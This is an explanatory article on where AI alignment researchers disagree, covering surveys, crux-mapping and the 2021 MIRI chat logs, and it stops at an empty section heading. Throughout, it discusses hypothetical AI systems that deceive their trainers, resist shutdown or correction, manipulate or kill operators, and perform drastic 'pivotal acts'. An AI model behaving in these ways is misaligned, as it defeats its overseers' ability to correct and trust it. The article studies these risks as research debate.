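# Where AI alignment researchers disagree: what recorded debates, surveys and crux maps have shown

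## What alignment researchers disagree about and how the disagreement has been studied

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The hardest version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as able as people at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system might develop goals its makers never wanted and be competent enough to keep them. Alignment researchers mostly agree that this could happen but disagree, sometimes enormously, about how likely it is and how hard it will be to prevent. Some expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, while others expect engineers to find and fix the faults in time. Since 2019, researchers have tried to identify exactly where they disagree by publishing their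 debates, diagramming the disputed claims, surveying one another and, in one study, pairing worried forecasters with sceptical ones.

The word "alignment" has acquired several meanings, which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort into three groups in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. A system may count as aligned because it reliably does the task people give it, because it does not create or worsen undesirable social trends, or because it does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world. The third meaning reflects the fear that a capable system would take control. These ideals can conflict. Training a chatbot to make fewer things up makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object because it also makes the system more competent. Nearly all the debates since 2019 are about takeover, and the phrase "AI alignment"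 first appeared in the literature on that risk, around 2016.

### The central problems

Specifying what we want a machine to do is harder than it looks. Suppose someone builds a machine to fill a cauldron and scores it 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The machine's estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, and each further bucket raises it slightly, so the machine keeps pouring while the floor floods. The designer can add a penalty for wet floors, and then another for the next problem. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) describes the general worry that a superintelligent system would behave as if it maximised some utility function (a rule that scores every outcome), and that nobody can write one that precisely describes human values.

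AI systems become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The operators must either trust designs they cannot check or refuse them all and lose much of what the system could do for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this point to alignment research itself. It argues that when a task is hard to supervise, the results will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do the work. Developers could then believe that a dangerous system is safe even though no agent had tried to mislead them.

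A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it would pursue later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, Shah agreed that if misaligned AI caused human extinction, it would almost certainly do so through deception. He found this more reassuring than most people do, because he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people in an earlier, non-fatal case.

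Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. If the cauldron-filling machine has an off switch and someone presses it too early, the cauldron stays empty and the machine scores 0. A machine that only maximizes its score therefore has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) describe a more hopeful possibility, pictured as a basin. A system that tries to help its overseer will also try to learn what the overseer wants and to keep any subsystems it builds aligned. Small errors then tend to correct themselves, and only a large one pushes the system out of the basin. To find out whether the basin is broad enough to rely on, some researchers would experiment and fix errors as they go, while others want a new mathematical theory of preferences first.

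Researchers also disagree about whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Suppose the coin sits at the far right in every level of a training game. An agent that has learned to run right and an agent that has learned to fetch the coin behave identically until somebody moves the coin. Pessimists cite evolution as a precedent, since natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans pursue pleasure even where it works against fitness. Christiano was not persuaded by this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019. He thought a person breeding animals might well produce one modestly smarter than a human that was also docile and friendly. On his account, the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reply that the friendliness would not survive radical changes in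 the animal's intelligence or situation. Christiano did not see why it had to, since the friendly animal could help to breed the next one.

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave an earlier, more practical list of five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists them as negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift (a change between the conditions of training and those of use). Much of the later disagreement is about deception and resistance to shutdown, which have no separate headings in that list.

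### The people and where they started

Seven people do most of the arguing. In early September 2021, according to MIRI's summary of his view, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the situation was "incredibly grim" because the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising idea for changing that. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, largely agreed, and set out the leadership's outlook that month in comments on a report about power-seeking AI.

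Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, and admitted that he had made the number up. Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he gave AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, an extremely rough estimate of a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-run future. He had moved to DeepMind by 2021 and was head of AGI safety and alignment there when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in 2026.

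Ngo, at OpenAI by late 2021, took the risk seriously but wanted the case for it to explain concretely how people would deploy such systems and how harm would follow. Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had forecast the arrival of advanced AI with a method called "biological anchors", which starts from estimates of how much computation brains and evolution have used. Carl Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reasoned from trends in computing, AI performance and the economy. The 2021 affiliations come from *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a published series of chat logs in which all seven took part.

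Christiano's 10% and Shah's 90% are estimates of different things, even though they add up to 100%. Christiano estimated lost value, counting only the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. Shah estimated the chance of avoiding extinction by one route, before adjusting for what other researchers believed.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. *Double Crux*, a short entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One thinks it is safe because it has no crocodiles, and the other thinks it is unsafe because it does. Whether the lake has crocodiles is a crux for both of them, which makes it a double crux, so they can stop arguing about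 safety and go and look for crocodiles.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, turned this into a procedure. Suppose, to use CFAR's example, that Ann believes claim A, that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and Bob does not. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, such that Ann would give up A if B were false and Bob would accept A if B were true. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ann and Bob have then in effect agreed that B implies A and that not-B implies not-A, which CFAR counts as progress even before anyone has checked B.

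To find B, Ann and Bob first agree on what their words mean and pick specific test cases. Each then lists cruxes alone before they compare lists. When they find a candidate, they imagine it turning out true, then false, and ask whether their conclusions would change. If B is still too vague to investigate, they repeat the search for a claim C that would change their minds about B.

The procedure works less well when a view has no single support. CFAR allows for this, since a person may hold eight supporting claims of which any five would be enough. Christiano's optimism in 2019 was similar, resting on several "saving throws": there may be no real problem, ordinary effort may be enough if there is one, theorists may solve it on paper, or people may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. Refuting one of these would not refute the others. The closest he came to offering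 a crux was to say he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if aligning AI built from existing techniques were insolubly hard and there would never be better evidence of this to show people than there already was, with both conditions required.

### Why outsiders found the disagreement hard to locate

Much of the argument took place in private. Christiano told AI Impacts that he and MIRI had made little progress when they debated why aligning AI of the present kind should be so hard, and the interview's summary calls many of their remaining disagreements "messy". Public writing tended to continue these earlier discussions. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) returned to a bottleneck he had named in "my last discussion with Paul", and conceded that he was not sure he understood the system he was criticising. Outsiders were unlikely to understand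 it better. When MIRI published its chat logs in 2021, its list of background material included two long books, Yudkowsky's *Rationality: A–Z* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The participants also used words differently, including "alignment". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined alignment, or more exactly "intent alignment", as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. MIRI had adopted "AI alignment" as a neutral replacement for its older term "Friendly AI", and by Christiano's account it called an AI aligned if running it produces good outcomes. A well-meaning assistant that misjudges its employer's wishes and does great damage is therefore aligned in Christiano's sense but not in MIRI's. If an aligned AI later built another AI that turned out to be dangerous, MIRI would also tend to count that as part of the alignment problem, while Christiano would leave it to the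 first AI, which by then should be much smarter than the people who made it.

Alignment researchers seem to disagree mostly about substance rather than definitions. Christiano thought that if he and MIRI were shown the same set of AGIs and all their behaviour, they would probably agree about which were aligned, unless MIRI was applying its outcome-based definition. He thought they would still disagree greatly about how hard the problem is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which classifies points of divergence in debates over existential risk from AI, supports this view: about 37% concerned causal models (what leads to what), 25% forecasts and only 3% definitions. The 3% is probably an underestimate, because two people who unknowingly use a word in different senses will appear to disagree about facts or forecasts and will be classified that way.

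### The exercises

Each way of studying the disagreement has limits. A transcript shows how two people respond to each other's reasons, or fail to, but two people are a small sample. This applies to the 2021 logs and to their sequel, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chat between Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. A diagram such as Cottier and Shah's shows how claims bear on one another but not who holds them. Cottier and Shah also chose topics that interested them and left out premises they thought uncontroversial.

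Surveys reach more people but gather less detail from each, and their results depend heavily on who replies. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, recruited nearly all of their roughly 125 respondents through an open post on LessWrong, so the response rate can't be calculated, and those who answered probably differ from those who didn't. One strength of the survey is that researchers gave both their own views and their guesses about the community's. CaML, a group that works on compassion in AI systems, describes its polls in *What is the alignment community thinking*. It suspected that its expert panel cared more than most about animal welfare. Respondents had read terms such as "suffering" and "neglected" in different ways, and the organisers concluded that confusion over words was adding to the disagreement.

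Other surveys cover AI researchers in general, not only alignment researchers. Ananya Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on one by University College London with more than 4,000 participants. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replies that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points out that earlier surveys had not measured how familiar respondents were with the arguments, or which beliefs lay behind their scepticism.

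More polling may not do much to settle these disagreements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and then answer again. Misalignment was one of the risks they disagreed about more, and estimates are hard to calibrate without historical cases. The study suggests adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree help design a study to find what evidence would bring their views together. Forecasters had already tried this on AI risk in 2023.

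| Date | Kind | Who took part | How many | The question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Interviews by AI Impacts | Christiano and Shah, as part of a series | 2 | Why be optimistic about AI risk? |
| August 2019 | Diagram | Cottier and Shah | 2 authors | Which hypotheses favour which arguments and research approaches? |
| August 2020 | Survey | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 replies to 135 invitations | Which catastrophe scenarios are most likely? |
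| 2021 | Survey | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 replies to about 117 invitations | How likely is an existential catastrophe from too little safety research, or from AI that does not do what its deployers intend? |
| September–November 2021 | Chat logs, published by MIRI | Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo, Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Shah and others | At least 11 | How hard is alignment, above all for an AI able to perform a "pivotal act" (one that stops any later AI from destroying the world)? How fast will AI advance? |
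| 2021–2022 | Diagram with probabilities, building on the 2019 one | A team including Cottier | 7 authors | How do the disputed claims combine into an estimate of risk? |
| March 2022 | Interviews | AI researchers | About 100 | What do they make of the arguments for AI risk? |
| 2022 | Chat log | Alexander and Yudkowsky | 2 | How hard is it to give an AGI the right goals? |
| From June 2022 | Written replies to a list by Yudkowsky | Christiano, DeepMind researchers and others | Several | Which of the listed arguments for doom hold up? |
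| June–October 2022 | Forecasting tournament | Experts and practised forecasters | 169 | How likely is a catastrophe by 2100, and can others' arguments change the estimate? |
| December 2022 | Discussions on Slack | Staff of the AI safety company Conjecture, with Christiano and others | Mostly pairs | Why do the two sides differ about alignment? |
| 2023 | Adversarial collaboration | Worried and sceptical forecasters | 11 of each | What evidence would bring their estimates together? |
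| 2023 | Survey by AI Impacts | Authors at leading AI conferences | 2,778 | When will AI reach various milestones, and how likely is extinction? |
| 2024 | Survey | Alignment researchers, recruited by Berg and colleagues | About 125 | Is the field on track, and what do colleagues think? |
| 2025 | Survey, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | AI experts | 111 | How well do they know the safety arguments, and why do some doubt them? |
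| 2025 | Survey, reported by Karanam | AI researchers | Over 4,000 | Does an existential threat from AI concern them? |
| June 2026 | Delphi study, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | International experts | 272 | How severe are the risks, who is vulnerable and who is responsible? |
| July 2026 | Polls by CaML | Forum readers and a panel of researchers | 1,444 votes on 15 statements; panel of 14 | Do they agree with contested statements about alignment? |

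## The 2021 recorded conversations on how hard alignment is

In September 2021 MIRI set up private Discord channels where Yudkowsky could argue with people who thought alignment was easier than he did. The conversations lasted until late November, and MIRI published them in instalments up to February 2022. They total about 199,000 words. Christiano argued with Yudkowsky mainly about how fast AI would advance, while Ngo and later Shah argued with him about how hard AI would be to align.

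MIRI called the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Its staff fixed typos, reworded a handful of confusing sentences and moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow. They cut nothing of substance except the names of a few people who preferred anonymity.

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked live on four days between 5 September and 4 October. Soares moderated, calling breaks, paraphrasing both men and asking them to paraphrase each other. Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries in a shared document and Yudkowsky corrected them, sometimes word by word. Where Ngo had written that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, and wanted the claim to be conditional on people carrying on as they were. Most of his claims in these conversations are conditional in the same way. He thought a textbook from a hundred years in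 the future would let people build a superintelligence safely, and that nobody was on course to work out its contents in time.

The format had drawbacks. Yudkowsky later noted that he had come to his first sessions with Ngo with things to say, while Ngo had come with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's replies look evasive. He also asked readers not to describe anything he said as his "main" argument, because he chose his points to suit the person he was talking to. In November, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the two had to go over this again because Shah's draft newsletter summary used that phrase. Shah asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a great deal or hardly at all. The question was fair because an argument Yudkowsky built around Ngo's doubts might not be the one his own pessimism rests on.

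### Why someone would have to act

Yudkowsky's case starts just after someone builds AGI. He thought that, at best, only a very few groups would have the technology for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if run with enough computing power. He argued that humanity would survive only if one of the early groups used its AGI to stop everyone else, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was to build self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules and have them melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He used this example to convey how powerful the act would have to be and how far outside acceptable politics, not to propose it. He had something easier to align in mind but didn't say what it was. The act would also have to be beyond unaided human ability, because otherwise people could do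 it now.

Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act: using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this even more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end." Later the same day, Yudkowsky said that many people are optimistic because they think less dangerous uses of AGI can save the world, and called this "a big ol' crux of mine". The two cruxes are not quite the same claim, but they come close to a shared disagreement about whether an AI can be useful enough to end the danger without being dangerous itself. Most of what Ngo and Yudkowsky said over the next month bears on that question.

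Ngo agreed to argue in terms of pivotal acts but complained that the framing "builds in doom by default". He rejected the premise that only a drastic technical act will end the danger. He expected AI of roughly human level to create great wealth and useful science first, in a world that was taking AGI much more seriously. He also suggested two less drastic acts. AI might monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to run a joint one without suspecting each other of racing in secret, or it might help produce evidence of the danger that frightened leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky answered that the monitoring was either politically impossible or too weak to work, and that producing such compelling arguments would be superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to try to align.

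Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo thought politics was his strength, and their evidence was mostly historical analogy. On 14 September Yudkowsky took the hotline between Washington and Moscow as roughly the most cooperation anyone could expect, and thought it likelier that governments would prepare for AGI as they had for the 2007 mortgage crisis. Ngo said one could equally conclude from Covid that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and pointed out that the American drug regulator had stopped hospitals from using their own tests. Ngo made a better point on 4 October, when he said that a pessimist in the 1930s would have called the real history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky half agreed, but noted that nuclear bombs, unlike AI, do not make their owners more and more money as they are scaled up towards an unknown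 threshold where they ignite the atmosphere. Shulman changed Yudkowsky's view slightly by arguing that the whole world depends on a single supply chain for advanced chips. Yudkowsky conceded that controlling AI chips might therefore take cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second.

### Searching for outcomes

The next step in the argument is that any act powerful enough to count needs what Yudkowsky called consequentialism, a process that searches over possible courses of events and outputs those that score highest. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory. A cat hunting a mouse is a modest example. If the mouse is somewhere else, the cat moves differently but still catches it. No single part of the cat's brain has to run a search, because past successes and failures have adjusted many parts so that together they steer the cat towards the mouse.

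People tend to attribute the danger to an AI's desires, so Yudkowsky also asked them to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, the machine will emit the outputs that kill them. Those outputs lead to more paperclips because of how the world is, so any search strong enough to find the best route to paperclips will find them too.

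Ngo replied by describing a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. It takes a situation and a goal, writes a plan, and does nothing else. He argued that this system reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist, since it does not choose its own outputs to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he pointed out that its operators could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, and it would then be the kind of system Ngo was trying to avoid, without any internal change.

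Much of this disagreement was over the meaning of "consequentialism." In his notes on the first two sessions, Soares wrote that Ngo was asking where in the cat the consequentialism was, while Yudkowsky traced the cat's apparent consequentialism to its brain and its evolutionary history together. Yudkowsky used the word for a property of plans. Soares gave the example of a company-founding plan that succeeds virtually every time, whatever competitors do. Such a plan must include ways to notice and get around obstacles, whether or not its author wanted anything. Having people carry out the plan does not remove this property, because the people become part of how it works.

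After clearing that up, they still disagreed about the AI itself. Ngo asked whether training might produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI that designs nanotechnology and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He also doubted that the AI's thinking would split that way at all. He compared the hope of separating the two to training a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but the first system training produces that drives red cars well will be able to drive blue cars too. Ngo agreed that hard plans need search, but denied it followed that the search would also cover the humans, at least for the first systems to exceed human ability.

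### Lasers and strawberries

Soares gave the clearest account of why a powerful planner would be expected to resist correction. He argued that if GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, wrote a detailed plan to save the world, the plan would fail partly because its steps would work against one another. For example, a plan might call for trading five oranges for two apples and later trading the two apples for four oranges, for a net loss of one orange. A plan that avoids all waste of this kind looks as if it were guided by a single consistent set of preferences. Borrowing an image from Yudkowsky, Soares compared such a plan to a laser, in which all the photons point the same way.

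In one analogy from the conversations, under which Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY", carrying out a plan is like aiming a beam at a small, distant target. To hit the target, the plan has to refocus the beam when there is fog and redirect it when there are mirrors. A person who shuts the AI down is like fog, and a person who tries to change its aims is like a mirror. The developers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except their own interventions.

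Yudkowsky's direct evidence was MIRI's own failure. People at a workshop had spent several days trying to design systems that would let people shut them down without steering people into doing so, and others had refuted every design. This is decent evidence that nobody knows how to write corrigibility into a formal model of a rational agent, but weaker evidence about systems that developers train on examples. Ngo suggested that training might succeed where theory had not. If developers rewarded obedience in a very large body of data, it might become about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct, which people only occasionally override. Yudkowsky cited evolution, which had selected for reproductive success but produced creatures that want only its correlates. Ngo pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them pursue. An AI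 that has learned from human writing would presumably have a concept of obedience, which is a real difference, though it does not show that training would lead the AI to pursue the right concept.

Yudkowsky concluded that any system strong enough to perform a pivotal act is already dangerous. On 14 September he and Ngo tried to work out how strong such a system would be. Yudkowsky's benchmark was an AI that builds a system able to produce a pair of strawberries that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, and set them on a plate. He expected the world to end before anyone managed this safely. He used this benchmark to define powerful AI when he did not want to begin by arguing about pivotal acts. He reasoned that the AI would have to invent a whole branch of engineering in an area where detailed simulations take too much computing power to run in large numbers, and that an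 AI capable of this could do a great deal else.

Just before this, Soares had restated the disagreement, which was about the order in which abilities would arrive. Yudkowsky expected no long period of "half-capable" systems between those that memorise patterns and those with laser-like planning. Ngo had placed much of his hope in that period, because people could learn practical alignment during it, and might even use the systems they had to end the danger. Yudkowsky replied that if such a period arrived, he would have no right to complain.

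### Whether the theory had predicted anything

Ngo's more general complaint was that Yudkowsky trusted large abstractions too much. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could advance suddenly through recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly uses its improved abilities to redesign itself. AI then became far more capable without doing this. Yudkowsky said that his argument had concerned what happens once an AI is smart enough, which he still believed, and that his mistake was to overlook a more mundane route to the same result, in which people simply used more computing power. Ngo replied that such arguments always need the further premise that nothing else will happen first and make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should state such premises out loud. He granted that there might be another surprise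 before AGI but thought that expecting a helpful one was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball had come up right.

Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, and Yudkowsky's consequentialism is a looser version of it. Yudkowsky offered two predictions: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops somebody from making money, they will look for a way round it. Ngo found these too obvious to count. Yudkowsky compared them to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which is also obvious but still a prediction of the theory. He added that only two general optimisers could be studied, natural selection and human beings, so a theory of general optimisers could hardly do more than fit what everyone already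 knew. He said he was less confident than a physicist dismissing a perpetual motion machine.

Ngo later made the objection more precise in a comment that Shah and Yudkowsky had in front of them when they talked. He questioned whether the idea was defined well enough to predict anything. He gave George Soros's theory of reflexivity as an example of an idea that is not, and said he wanted to be able to "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

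Ngo objected that nobody had shown expected utility theory to describe the systems that training will produce, but he did not say the theory is false. I think he has the better of this exchange, because Yudkowsky's everyday examples fit an AI with many weak and conflicting wants just as well as one whose planning is tightly focused. Yudkowsky did make one good point in return when he asked why Ngo had not demanded advance predictions from Christiano's 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, much of which is also about explaining the past.

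### Narrow AI and bounded tasks

After three sessions questioning Yudkowsky's views, Ngo set out his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began with chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding. People had once expected these to need something like general intelligence, but systems that were useless at nearly everything else had mastered them. He expected this to continue until narrow systems surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

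Yudkowsky was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with an AI designing nanomachinery that protein-based factories could build. He called that a different order of problem, and noted that it leads to a pivotal act while proving the Riemann Hypothesis does not.

At their last session, on 4 October, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky said it would require, among other things, discarding the generalisations behind earlier answers, finding new ways to represent the questions, and planning how to answer them, all in domains where simulating a billion examples is impractical. He said AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lacked the necessary concepts and had no way to invent them. Ngo asked whether engineers had really needed deep principles to build early engines.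 Yudkowsky said they had, because steam engines did not work properly until people could calculate quantities of heat.

Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", but he still expected people to get better at getting work out of narrow systems, for instance by training one to supply the simulations that another lacked. Yudkowsky replied that if there are too few examples to train an AI, there are also too few to train a second AI to generate more. This is right when the examples are the only source of information, but it is less convincing where scientists know the underlying physics and can calculate small cases, as they can for molecules.

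Ngo's other hope was reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, in which people reward a system for doing well at a job with a definite end. He thought a catastrophe would most likely come from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system pursues goals over long periods in a rich environment. He expected this to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed that the environments would be hard to build, arguing that it is usually easier to set a hard problem than to solve one. He agreed with one interpretation of Ngo's proposal for bounded tasks, but thought the safety came from the boundedness and almost none of it from human feedback. He accepted that bounded tasks are safer but denied that tasks so bounded could save the world.

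### Shallow and deep thinking

Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a mass of shallow memorised patterns, and thought that general intelligence depends on deeper patterns that link understanding to action. Ngo saw these as two ends of one scale. He argued that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must begin to find what they have in common and infer some parts from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models, which made it less convincing as a prediction of them. Yudkowsky replied that even if Ngo was right, the GPT design might not reach the deep end of the scale, just as earlier designs had not.

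They also argued about how humans came to differ from other apes. Ngo doubted that our ancestors had acquired a radically new way of thinking after they split from the ancestors of chimpanzees, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and the time was so short. He gave more weight to small adaptations combined with a culture in which skills could accumulate. On this view, AI will not make a similar jump, because developers train it on the products of human culture from the start. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have thresholds of its own. Unlike a brain, an AI can run on more hardware, which he described as "like communication between humans, but squared".

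Shulman, commenting on Ngo's document, described a different way that ability could lie on a smooth scale and still produce surprises. A mind that makes fewer errors at each step may become vastly better at long chains of reasoning. For example, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so about 90% of the time. If this mechanism is real, Ngo could be right that the underlying ability grows steadily and Yudkowsky could be right that the visible change is sudden.

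Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's view of the limits of narrow AI by pointing out that even a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence has general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. If narrow AI will one day be better at science than that person but never as good as a leading scientist, its limit must fall in the small gap between two people with similar brains, which would be an odd coincidence. Yudkowsky avoided this by guessing that narrow AI would stall below the tenth percentile. Ngo called this a strong prediction and proposed testing it by having a person study an economics textbook for a month and then take the same test as GPT-3. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He also allowed that narrow AI might get papers past scientific reviewers, because he had a low opinion of the reviewers. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find a test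 on which they would make opposite predictions.

Ngo was right to be frustrated by Yudkowsky's argument about depth. Asked to imagine an AI that learned to produce credible hypotheses about nanotechnology by training on scientific papers, Yudkowsky said this would probably mean its makers had trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". If good science is itself the sign of depth, then no amount of good science from AI can show that shallow thinking is enough. Testing the claim would require a separate measure of depth, and the two had touched on one on 5 September, which was to give a system examples slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Until someone settles on a measure of that kind, the argument relies too heavily on the word "deep". In his closing notes, Soares similarly listed as a crux whether "deep generality" is a good concept at all, along with how easily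 politics or tamer AI could end the danger.

### Whether alignment carries over to new situations

Shah conceded more than Ngo had. He said he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger and that plans with a large effect on the world require it. But he thought partial measures might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. For example, a system that only writes plans could cause extinction only through a plan so complicated that the people carrying it out did not see where it led. He also thought there was a fair chance that the planning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, and he expected some cooperation to avoid the riskiest systems.

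Yudkowsky suspected that optimists like Shah picture their helpful AI designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving hints to a mathematician when asked how safe it is. He therefore asked for examples of AI helping with alignment. Shah suggested that an AI might label the parts of a neural network with names people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave, which developers could then train against. Yudkowsky said such tricks had always been the plan. He expected better inspection to give us stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill us, but no way to make them stop. Shah answered that training against bad inputs does change the system. He concluded that they had not yet found the crux, since both now had the same kind of help in mind but disagreed about how much it would achieve.

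The crux emerged when Shah described a training method. People would show an AI emails and posts from the internet and rate its replies, staying within domains where the AI is too weak to do damage or fool them, and hope that its good behaviour carried over to domains where it is powerful. Yudkowsky pointed out that they could not train it directly in the powerful domains, because the first bad output there would kill everyone and leave nobody to label it. He said, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." By optimisation he meant the ability to steer towards outcomes. Natural selection gave humans this kind of ability on the savannah, and it took them to the Moon, but the goal of genetic fitness did not carry over. He thought corrigibility would not generalise as optimisation does, because it conflicts with the structure that makes planning work.

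Shah said of his training scheme that he saw "no particular reason for it to be safe" and no strong reason for it to be unsafe either, and he would not be hugely shocked if the AI picked up the right lesson from the weak domains. He also reversed the car example, arguing that nobody would accept that training a robot only on blue cars guarantees that it will drive red ones badly, so the mere fact that a situation is new cannot show that good behaviour will fail there. Yudkowsky agreed, so his prediction depends entirely on the claim that corrigibility is unnatural for a good planner. Shah denied that the laser analogy establishes this claim. He asked whether a person of enhanced intelligence would be unable to help an alien civilisation improve its world with a plan that the aliens could still correct. He thought it strange to believe that such a person could not, but he did not see how Yudkowsky's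 position avoided that conclusion.

Shah and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "corrigibility" for a while. Shah's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible steps. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, said that such an AI would stop taking correction once it had learned enough. If its starting assumptions led it to the right answer, "you'd be home free, sure", but he thought nobody knew such assumptions or would find them. Soares explained that the purpose of corrigibility is to survive having got something wrong. The next day Shah concluded that everyone had wanted roughly the same behaviour for different reasons. He had been thinking of a way to home in on good goals, and Yudkowsky of a way to survive bad ones.

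The distinction matters when training weak systems. Soares noted that a young AI may accept correction because it is corrigible, because it has good goals that correction happens to serve, or because it has other goals and expects to be shut down if it resists. All three would look the same to the people rating its replies, but only the corrigible AI would keep accepting correction once it was strong.

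### A method that everyone would use

Shah later described how the danger could end without a pivotal act. Someone would find an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to use, and governments would deal with the few who didn't use it. This rejects the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that because many groups will soon have AGI, one of them must stop the rest. The spread of AGI is fatal only if the systems are misaligned, and with a cheap method nearly all of them would be aligned.

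Yudkowsky had already said that people could build a safe superintelligence if they had the textbook from the future, and that much of his concern was about what would happen before then. He and Shah disagreed about whether anyone could learn how to do it in time. Shah thought there was a substantial chance that ordinary techniques would improve until they were good enough, though he was not confident of it. Yudkowsky thought that the techniques that are easy to find would work on weak systems and fail on strong ones.

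Yudkowsky sketched for Shah a disaster at DeepMind, where Shah worked. A system that has learned from games, text and real-world tasks starts trying to manipulate the people around it. The researchers recognise the warning, but the easy fixes only hide it, and meanwhile AGI becomes easier for everyone else to build. Shah accepted that the story holds if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believed. The researchers in the story have an easy method, but not one that still works when the system is strong enough to matter.

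## The 2021 recorded conversations on the speed of AI progress, and the bet that came out of them

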